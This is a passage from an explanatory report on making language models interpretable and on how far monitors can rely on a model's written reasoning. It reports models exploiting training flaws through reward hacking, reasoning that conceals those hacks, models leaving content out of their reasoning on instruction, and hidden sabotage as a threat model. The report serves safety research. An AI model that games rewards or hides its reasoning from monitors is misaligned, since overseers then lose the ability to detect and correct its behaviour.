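*minimize the expected number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ τ*

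The expected number is the sum of all the gates' chances of being open. To handle the limit, the program combines both goals in one total:

*total = expected open gates + λ × (loss − τ)*

The program alternates between changing the model's weights to lower the total and adjusting the multiplier *λ*, which it raises if the loss is above the target and lowers if the loss is below. Shutting gates reduces the total most when *λ* is small, but improving predictions reduces it more when *λ* is large. Because *λ* adjusts during training, nobody has to guess the right balance in advance. When one model's loss suddenly jumped, the pressure to shut gates eased automatically until the model recovered.

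Draye and colleagues found that training was more stable when they also penalized differences between the new model's predictions and the original's. They converted two models on a single H100 processor:

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
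| Training time | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their target losses, and OLMo kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. On Guide Labs' curve for ordinary next-token models, the target losses correspond to compute multipliers of about 1.1 for GPT-2 and 1.3 for OLMo. These figures are rough because the curve was fitted to different models, but both are far below those for OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers.

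The conversion doesn't reduce the compute needed to run the models. They still compare every pair of positions to determine which gates to open, and the new attention code is slightly less efficient than the standard fast version.

### Smaller circuits and clearer attribution graphs

To find circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked attention heads and links by how much each affected the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, and counted how many heads and links they had to keep to preserve 90 percent of that preference. On a task that involved copying the next letter of a repeated sequence, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the converted model needed 9. Across several tasks, such as working out which person receives a gift, the converted models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

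The reduction in heads is more informative than the reduction in links. A model that has lost over 99 percent of its links will tend to have circuits with few links, and Zhang's work on pruned image models showed that a circuit can lose links without having fewer parts to understand.

Sparse attention also helps with a weakness of attribution graphs, which take attention patterns as given. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions of GPT-2 and studied the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". More than 40 heads carried 80 percent of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small" in the original model, compared with five in the converted one. They could then examine why those five heads attended to "large", and found that features for both "opposite" and "large" had shaped the keys at that token. Analysing one graph took minutes instead of hours.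 They didn't try this on OLMo because training a cross-layer transcoder for it would have taken too much computation.

### What sparse attention leaves unexplained

The gates show which positions a head reads, but not what the information means or what the MLPs do with it. Researchers still need transcoders or readable neurons for that. In a survey that Draye co-wrote, Barez and colleagues caution that features are units of analysis and don't explain a mechanism by themselves, even when designers build them into the model.

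The conversion also used short training texts of 512 tokens, although OLMo could originally read 2,048. In a separate trial, Draye and colleagues trained ordinary and sparse versions of Llama 3.2 1B on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. On two tests of finding a detail in a long text, the sparse version scored 91.9 and 92.2 percent, and the ordinary one 91.8 and 92.5. These results are encouraging, but MiniMax's windowed attention did badly at retrieval only on much longer texts, and Draye and colleagues didn't test whether circuits stay readable as texts get longer.

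The converted model does some of its work differently from the original. In GPT-2, only 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads for a task were the same before and after conversion. For individual links, the overlap was 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this, because they wanted the model to do the same work in simpler ways. But it means that a circuit in the converted model may not exist in the original, a problem OpenAI's bridges are meant to solve.

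### Making the words' contributions add up

B-cos conversion changes how a model multiplies, so that each word's contribution to the answer can be calculated exactly. Researchers first trained B-cos image models from scratch. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, converted existing ones, and Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, extended the method to language models. An ordinary unit multiplies its input *x* by weights *w* and adds a constant *b*. A B-cos unit drops the constant and shrinks weak matches:

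*ordinary output* = *w* · *x* + *b*

*B-cos output* = (*ŵ* · *x*) × |cos(*x*, *ŵ*)|^(*B* − 1)

Here *ŵ* is *w* rescaled to length one, and cos is the cosine similarity. With *B* set to 1.5, inputs of length one with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 produce outputs of 0.85 and 0.16. The strong match barely changes, but the weak one falls by almost half. Training therefore favours weights that closely match the relevant parts of the input.

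Without constants, the whole network's computation on a given text reduces to one weighted sum of the words' embeddings. But the weights depend on the text, and the network still computes them in a complicated way. As with Steerling's sum, a person can see how much each word counted but not why it received that weight.

Wang and colleagues converted BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, three older models that they used to classify text. The conversion needs little extra work because it happens while the model learns its task. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point on news topics and hate speech, but by 4.2 points on film reviews, from 94.1 to 89.9 percent. Training the converted model on general text first raised accuracy on the reviews to 91.8 percent, but took about ten times as many training steps.

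The explanations were tested by masking the words each one rated most important and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. By this measure, B-cos explanations beat the best post-hoc method on ordinary BERT by an average of 14.6 percentage points. The test has a weakness that masked fine-tuning is meant to correct.

### Teaching a model to cope with missing words

If a researcher masks "wonderful" in a film review and the model changes its answer, the word may have been important, or the model may have changed its answer because it rarely saw masked text in training. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, removed this ambiguity by changing the last stage of training. In each batch, they left half of the examples unchanged and masked anywhere from none to all of the words in each of the others.

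The experiments used RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large on 16 classification datasets. Accuracy on ordinary text didn't fall, but training took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and the larger model sometimes failed to learn two artificial tasks. When every word was masked, normally trained models did worse than always guessing the most common answer. The new models did about as well as that guess, which is the best result to expect when no words are visible. A statistical test also no longer flagged masked texts as unusual inputs for the new models.

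The converted model still needs a separate method to explain its answers, but it makes those explanations easy to test. Madsen and colleagues scored nine ways of ranking words by importance, with zero meaning no better than a random ranking. On short film reviews, masking each word in turn to see how the answer changed scored 171. Another common method, multiplying each word's embedding by the model's sensitivity to it, scored −12, which is worse than random.

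The method suits models that already learn by filling in masked words. Madsen and colleagues left text-generating models to later work, though diffusion models like Steerling already train on text with masked words.

This objection applies to Wang and colleagues' masking scores, since they didn't train their models on masked text in this way. They also ran a test without masks, in which they joined passages from different classes and checked whether an explanation for each class pointed to the right passage. B-cos explanations still had an advantage on this test, but a less consistent one than in the masking scores. They did best on news and hate speech, but on film reviews they scored 70.3 and the best post-hoc method scored 71.3.

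### Splitting trained weights into sparse factors

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrite each weight matrix *W* as the product of two matrices that contain many zeros:

*W* ≈ *A* × *B*

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit, which combines a limited set of the input numbers into one number and writes that to a limited set of outputs. A researcher can switch off any unit and measure the effect. Unlike the pieces in adversarial parameter decomposition, these units have sparse connections, and no separate network determines which ones are necessary for each input.

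To choose the factors, a program runs some text through the model, records the inputs *h* that reach the matrix, and minimizes the average error in its output:

*average of* ‖*hW* − *hAB*‖², *with at most K nonzero entries in A and B*

Yan and colleagues' method needed a few thousand tokens of text for one matrix in GPT-2, while transcoders needed about a million to reach similar accuracy. The method also produced circuits with fewer connections. Results were similar for one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model they tested.

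Replacing every matrix was harder because the errors accumulated. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2, using about a third as many nonzero weights, the loss was 3.90. They then adjusted the nonzero weights while keeping the zeros in place, which lowered the loss to 3.44. A model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but its training used 2.9 billion tokens, compared with 20.6 million for the conversion.

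That is a large saving, but it is relative to another sparse model, so it doesn't measure how much ability GPT-2 lost. The factors are also much denser than the weights of OpenAI's sparsest models. Sparse connections also don't guarantee that units have clear meanings. Yan and colleagues examined six prominent units in a circuit for choosing a larger number, and only four seemed to concern numbers or quantities.

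There are fewer results on fitting layers of concepts to trained models. "Codebook Features" describes a method that needs no labels because it builds each hidden state from a few entries in a learned list. The published results cover only fairly small language models and a few tasks.

### Why average loss is a weak equivalence check

Conversion has some of the advantages of incremental refactoring. It starts from a working model, a failed attempt loses days instead of months, and the result is usable straight away. However, Draye and colleagues changed the attention in every layer at once, rather than piece by piece as in the strangler fig pattern, and made the change gradual by shutting more gates over time.

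The larger difference is in the checks:

| Conversion | Largest model converted | Performance afterwards | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | OLMo-7B | Loss of about 2.29, up from 2.25 | Average loss and benchmarks |
| B-cos | BERT and similar models | Accuracy 1 to 4 points lower | Accuracy on the task |
| Masked fine-tuning | RoBERTa-large | Little or no loss of accuracy | Accuracy on the task |
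| Sparse factors | GPT-2 in full, one matrix of a 27-billion-parameter model | Loss of 3.44 for GPT-2 | Average loss |

In the library example, matching the average loss would be like checking that the new fines function collects about the same total each month. The total could stay the same even if some borrowers paid too much and others too little. The programmers instead compared the fines the two functions calculated for every loan.

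Average loss is an especially poor check on whether a conversion preserves rare behaviour. Suppose one token in 100,000 decides whether a model refuses a dangerous request, and the original model gives the refusal a probability of 90 percent. If a conversion cuts that to less than 1 percent, the loss on that token rises from about 0.1 to 5, but the average loss rises by only 0.00005. The limit for OLMo allowed an increase of 0.04, about 800 times as much.

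Sparse factors provide some evidence that fitting a model to typical text can make it less accurate elsewhere. Yan and colleagues compared their usual method with a version that copied the weights as closely as possible without using any text. At the same high sparsity, the usual method had a lower loss on ordinary text, but its weights were further from the original's (a relative error of 0.415, compared with 0.366). It had used its limited connections for the most common inputs. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that matching the average loss can't guarantee agreement on every input, and that their circuits may miss rare cases that matter for safety.

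B-cos conversion changed how BERT classified posts containing the word "black", which accuracy alone would not reveal. In Wang and colleagues' hate-speech data, people had labelled 49 percent of these posts as toxic. Ordinary BERT labelled 53 percent as toxic, the converted model with *B* at 1.5 labelled 57 percent, and a version with *B* at 2.5 labelled 74 percent. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 102 posts, in which case the first two models differ by only about four posts. The 74 percent result is harder to dismiss as chance. The stronger conversion seems to have made the model rely more on a misleading word, though its explanations may also make that reliance easier to notice.

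None of the four language-model papers reports whether a converted model still refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks or behaves the same when it identifies a prompt as a likely test. Tests on GPT-2 and OLMo-7B would have shown little about refusals, because their developers hadn't trained the versions used in these papers to refuse. A chat model would be a harder case, since converting it with ordinary web text could weaken behaviors it learned after pretraining, and its loss on web text might not change.

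The original model can answer any prompt, so a better check would be to run both versions on the same questions, including rare and hostile ones, and record where they disagree. Draye and colleagues already made this comparison during training by penalising differing predictions, but only on ordinary text. Some disagreement is inevitable, so someone would have to decide how much to accept for each kind of behaviour, with a much stricter limit for refusals than for the choice of an adjective.

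### Combining conversions

Sparse attention shows where information moves, and sparse factors show which numbers each part of the model reads and writes. A model with both might be much easier to follow than a model with only one. Draye and colleagues suggest combining sparse attention with sparse weights or with methods that limit superposition, but leave this to future work. None of the four papers combines its conversion method with another.

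Small increases in loss could add up over repeated conversions. Programmers can make a hundred changes to a program in a row if each leaves its behaviour exactly the same. If OLMo went through five conversions and each raised the loss by 0.04, it would end at 2.45. According to Guide Labs' curve, an ordinary model could reach that loss with about a quarter of the computation. Researchers would therefore need to compare each new version with the original model as well as the previous version.

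One conversion might also damage another. Sparse factors only approximate a head's query and key matrices, and a small error there could open a gate that should be shut. The closest thing to a test is Yan and colleagues' work on GPT-2, which combined 48 replacements of the same kind. The accumulated error was large until they trained all the new parts together, so combined conversions would probably need a final round of joint training too. That training would have to preserve both the zeros and the gates, or the model could become less readable as it recovered its performance.

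B-cos conversion and masked fine-tuning would be a good pair to try first because they would need less compute, since both take place while a small model learns a task. Training on masked text would also make the masking test of B-cos explanations valid.

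## Keeping a model's reasoning in readable text

A developer can also leave a network opaque and have it do its longer calculations in words. Most current language models already do this on hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This makes the model partly transparent, because people can read the steps, which are part of the computation, but can't see how the network got from one step to the next. Developers adopted written reasoning to make models more capable, and the readability was a side effect. By late 2026, models needed written reasoning less than before.

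### Why long calculations pass through words

In a transformer, information moves only upward through the layers, and attention carries it from earlier positions to later ones. A result from the last layer can therefore get back to the first layer only if the model outputs it as a token, which becomes part of the input for generating the next token.

Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, each step needs the result of the one before, and the model uses two layers per step. A model with 32 layers can complete at most 16 steps in one pass through the network. If it then writes down the sixteenth result, it can continue from there in the next pass, and it can finish the calculation in seven passes. Anyone reading the text can check the intermediate results it wrote down.

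At Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations between one readable point and the next. Operations that can happen at the same time count only once. Adding eight numbers therefore takes three steps instead of seven, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, the depth is at most:

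*depth* = 11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*

*T* is the number of tokens in the text. For the longest text the model accepts, the depth is 11,662 operations. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the whole calculation can be about 11.7 million operations long, but the part between one token and the next can't exceed 11,662.

Some designs remove the readable points. In a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. A thousand such steps could form a single unreadable calculation of about 11.7 million operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare how the depth grows in several designs, where *L* is the number of layers, *D* the size of the hidden state and *S* the number of latent reasoning steps:

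| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network, which updates a hidden state from token to token | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |
| Latent chain of thought | *L* × *S* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Model with an unreadable memory that lasts between queries | no limit |

A diffusion model such as Steerling-8B does about as well as an ordinary transformer on this measure, because it produces text each time it fills in some of the blanks. But a half-finished passage doesn't have to set out an argument, so the text at these intermediate steps may explain less of the model's reasoning. The measure also depends on someone's judgement of what counts as readable, and it gives only an upper limit on how much hidden reasoning a network could do, not the amount it actually does.

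### Ouro's repeated layers

Ouro, a family of small models from the Chinese company ByteDance, does more of its work in hidden states by running the same layers several times before it writes each token. With *M* standing for the full stack of layers, four loops give:

*scores for the next token* = output matrix applied to *M*(*M*(*M*(*M*(embedding))))

The larger Ouro model has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers, so looping through them four times makes it 192 layers deep. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that the 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameter models, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters on a wide range of benchmarks. Controlled experiments suggested that looping helps a model use its knowledge better but doesn't increase how much it stores.

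The saving is mainly in memory. Running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes roughly as much arithmetic as running a 10-billion-parameter model once, so the comparison with a 12-billion-parameter model shows little gain per unit of computation.

Ouro still writes tokens, so looping four times makes the hidden calculation before each token only about four times as long. This limit depends on the first loop at a new position being unable to read what later loops stored at earlier positions. Otherwise, results could move back down the network without passing through text.

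### The 2025 position paper

In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which argues for protecting readable reasoning. The paper gives two reasons why a monitor, usually another AI model, might detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. The first, necessity, is that a transformer can't do serial reasoning beyond a certain length without writing some of it down. The second, propensity, is that models often write down reasoning even when they don't need to. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training tasks.

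The argument from necessity has three premises:

1. The most serious harms, such as sabotage that has to go unnoticed, probably require long planning.
2. A transformer has to use text as working memory for long planning.
3. The model uses words in roughly their ordinary senses, because it learned language from people.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their case. Some harmful actions need little reasoning, and even on a hard task the text may leave out the part that matters. They also thought the third premise might fail as developers relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for correct answers whatever its reasoning looks like. Architectures that reason in hidden states would undermine the second premise.

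"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" asks developers to measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. It does not ask for an unconditional promise to preserve written reasoning, because some kinds of training on the reasoning might make models safer.

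### Testing whether the text reflects the computation

Most tests add a hint to a question and check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which hints changed models' answers but the reasoning never mentioned the hints.

A model may also solve a question without using the hint, so a fair score has to allow for that. Han Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, used this one:

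*score* = share of correct hinted answers whose reasoning credits the hint ÷ share of correct hinted answers that the hint caused

The score can't exceed 1. If a model is right 80 percent of the time with the hint and 40 percent without it, the hint caused at least half of the correct answers given with it. If the reasoning credits the hint in 30 percent of all those correct answers, the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

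They used this score to test whether more hidden computation makes text less informative. Ouro was suitable because its number of loops can change without retraining. In one of two stress tests, the prompt told the model not to mention the hint, and the smaller Ouro model's scores fell on three of the eight tasks:

| Task | 4 loops (default) | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
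| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The scores for written reasoning stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. Changes in accuracy didn't explain the declines. However, the logic task had only 50 questions, and eight loops is twice the number Ouro normally uses. Han Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no evidence that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor. That comparison is less controlled because the models also differed in training data.

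Other experiments test the argument from necessity. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which models that could succeed only with written reasoning struggled to keep a monitor from understanding it. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring failed in four Qwen and Gemma models even where the model needed the text to reach its answer. These findings are compatible because text can contain the steps of a calculation without mentioning why the model chose that calculation.

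Latent reasoning may also be less opaque than it sounds. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested whether monitors could tell that a model had relied on a hint in mathematics and question-answering tasks. For latent reasoning, the monitors used probes or translated the hidden states back into text. The kind of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals affected detection more than whether the reasoning was written or latent. However, these tests looked for a known influence, which is what probes detect best, while ordinary text can also reveal problems that nobody thought to look for.

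### What models could do without writing in late 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that several properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, write that some had weakened faster than the institute expected.

The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate estimate, covers a wider range of tasks and puts Astra's limit at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because Astra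 solved nearly all of the tasks. The forecasters who made it had earlier used data up to April 2026 to predict that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when the institute told them to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. This makes the text weaker evidence of the computation, because it may reflect an instruction about what to write. The institute tested only explicit instructions and has no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

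OpenAI's researchers have connected the growth in unwritten reasoning to pretraining. Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that a model's ability to reason without writing closely tracks its perplexity after pretraining. Perplexity is another way to express the pretraining loss:

*perplexity* = e^*loss*

A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, and a loss of 1.9 gives 6.7. A perplexity of 6.7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.7 equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity with every new model, so ordinary progress reduces the need for written reasoning even if nobody intends it. Some changes to the architecture had the same effect.

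The study also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI had reported earlier in 2026 that models had little such control, and that it fell with more training after pretraining, but this seemingly reassuring result hasn't held in general. Jeffrey Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect measures of how well a monitor would work, but conclude that models will get harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

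### The dispute over Astra's architecture

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* attributed some of Astra's improvement to a technique that also makes less of the model's thinking visible. The technique is recurrent depth, which runs layers repeatedly, as Ouro does. Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, said this might be the worst development for AI safety so far if the report was true.

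Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 position paper, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes this reply and takes it as ruling out the worst fears. Fortune (2026) reported that Pachocki also expected written reasoning to become harder to monitor for reasons unrelated to architecture. The machine-learning writer Raschka similarly says that repeating layers may reduce the number of written steps a model needs, but that making the model larger would too.

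If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, which dates from 2023, yet it can solve far harder problems without writing out its reasoning. Depth alone probably doesn't explain these results. Better pretraining seems to let a network do more with the same number of layers. Astra may still be much deeper than the models that came just before it, since Pachocki compared it only with GPT-4. Either way, limiting depth isn't enough to keep a model's reasoning in text, although it still prevents the hidden reasoning from growing as long as a latent chain of thought could.

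### What developers would give up

A developer who avoids hidden-state reasoning gives up some performance, but nobody has published a compute multiplier for frontier models. If the multiplier were two, for example, the developer would be about five months behind the frontier, a much shorter delay than for OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers. Ouro's results suggest that the main loss would be in memory. A latent chain of thought would also lower running costs, because it replaces many written tokens with a few hidden states.

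A few months may still be too much for a company whose competitors don't make the same choice. Pachocki warned of a "race into unmonitorability", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

Existing commitments are mostly about measurement and disclosure. OpenAI says preserving readable reasoning is a core goal of its research, and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the tests the company uses to measure it. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's evaluations by the time the model goes on the market, TNW reports. The report must include five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* accompanies a proposal that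 companies disclose how much latent reasoning their architectures allow. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, asks every leading company to publish how its models' unwritten reasoning changes with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. None of these measures limits opaque serial depth or requires developers to keep reasoning in text.

### Whether training can keep reasoning readable

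As models need written reasoning for fewer tasks, its readability depends more on habits they learn in training. Google has evidence that training can easily damage those habits. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experiment where training put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Google measured how often the reasoning failed to mention the model's reward hacks, which are solutions that exploit a flaw in how a program scores a task. The share of hacks left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run without that pressure, it stayed about the same.

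Other training can improve readability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes an extra training stage that encourages a model's reasoning to contain as much information as possible about its final output. When the researchers had deliberately made models' reasoning less informative, the stage restored much of what monitors could learn from it. It also helped monitors predict the safety-related behaviour of unaltered models on three benchmarks.

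The two results differ in what the training rewards. Training a model to make its reasoning look acceptable can teach it to leave out words that reveal misbehaviour while still misbehaving. Rewarding reasoning for information about the output gives the model a reason to include those words. This second approach is promising, but a model can learn to describe its outputs accurately without describing the calculation that produced them.

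An ordinary transformer still has to write out some of its reasoning during a long enough task, whatever its training. But many calculations that once had to appear in the text no longer do, and researchers need tools that read hidden states, such as the Jacobian lens, to check them.
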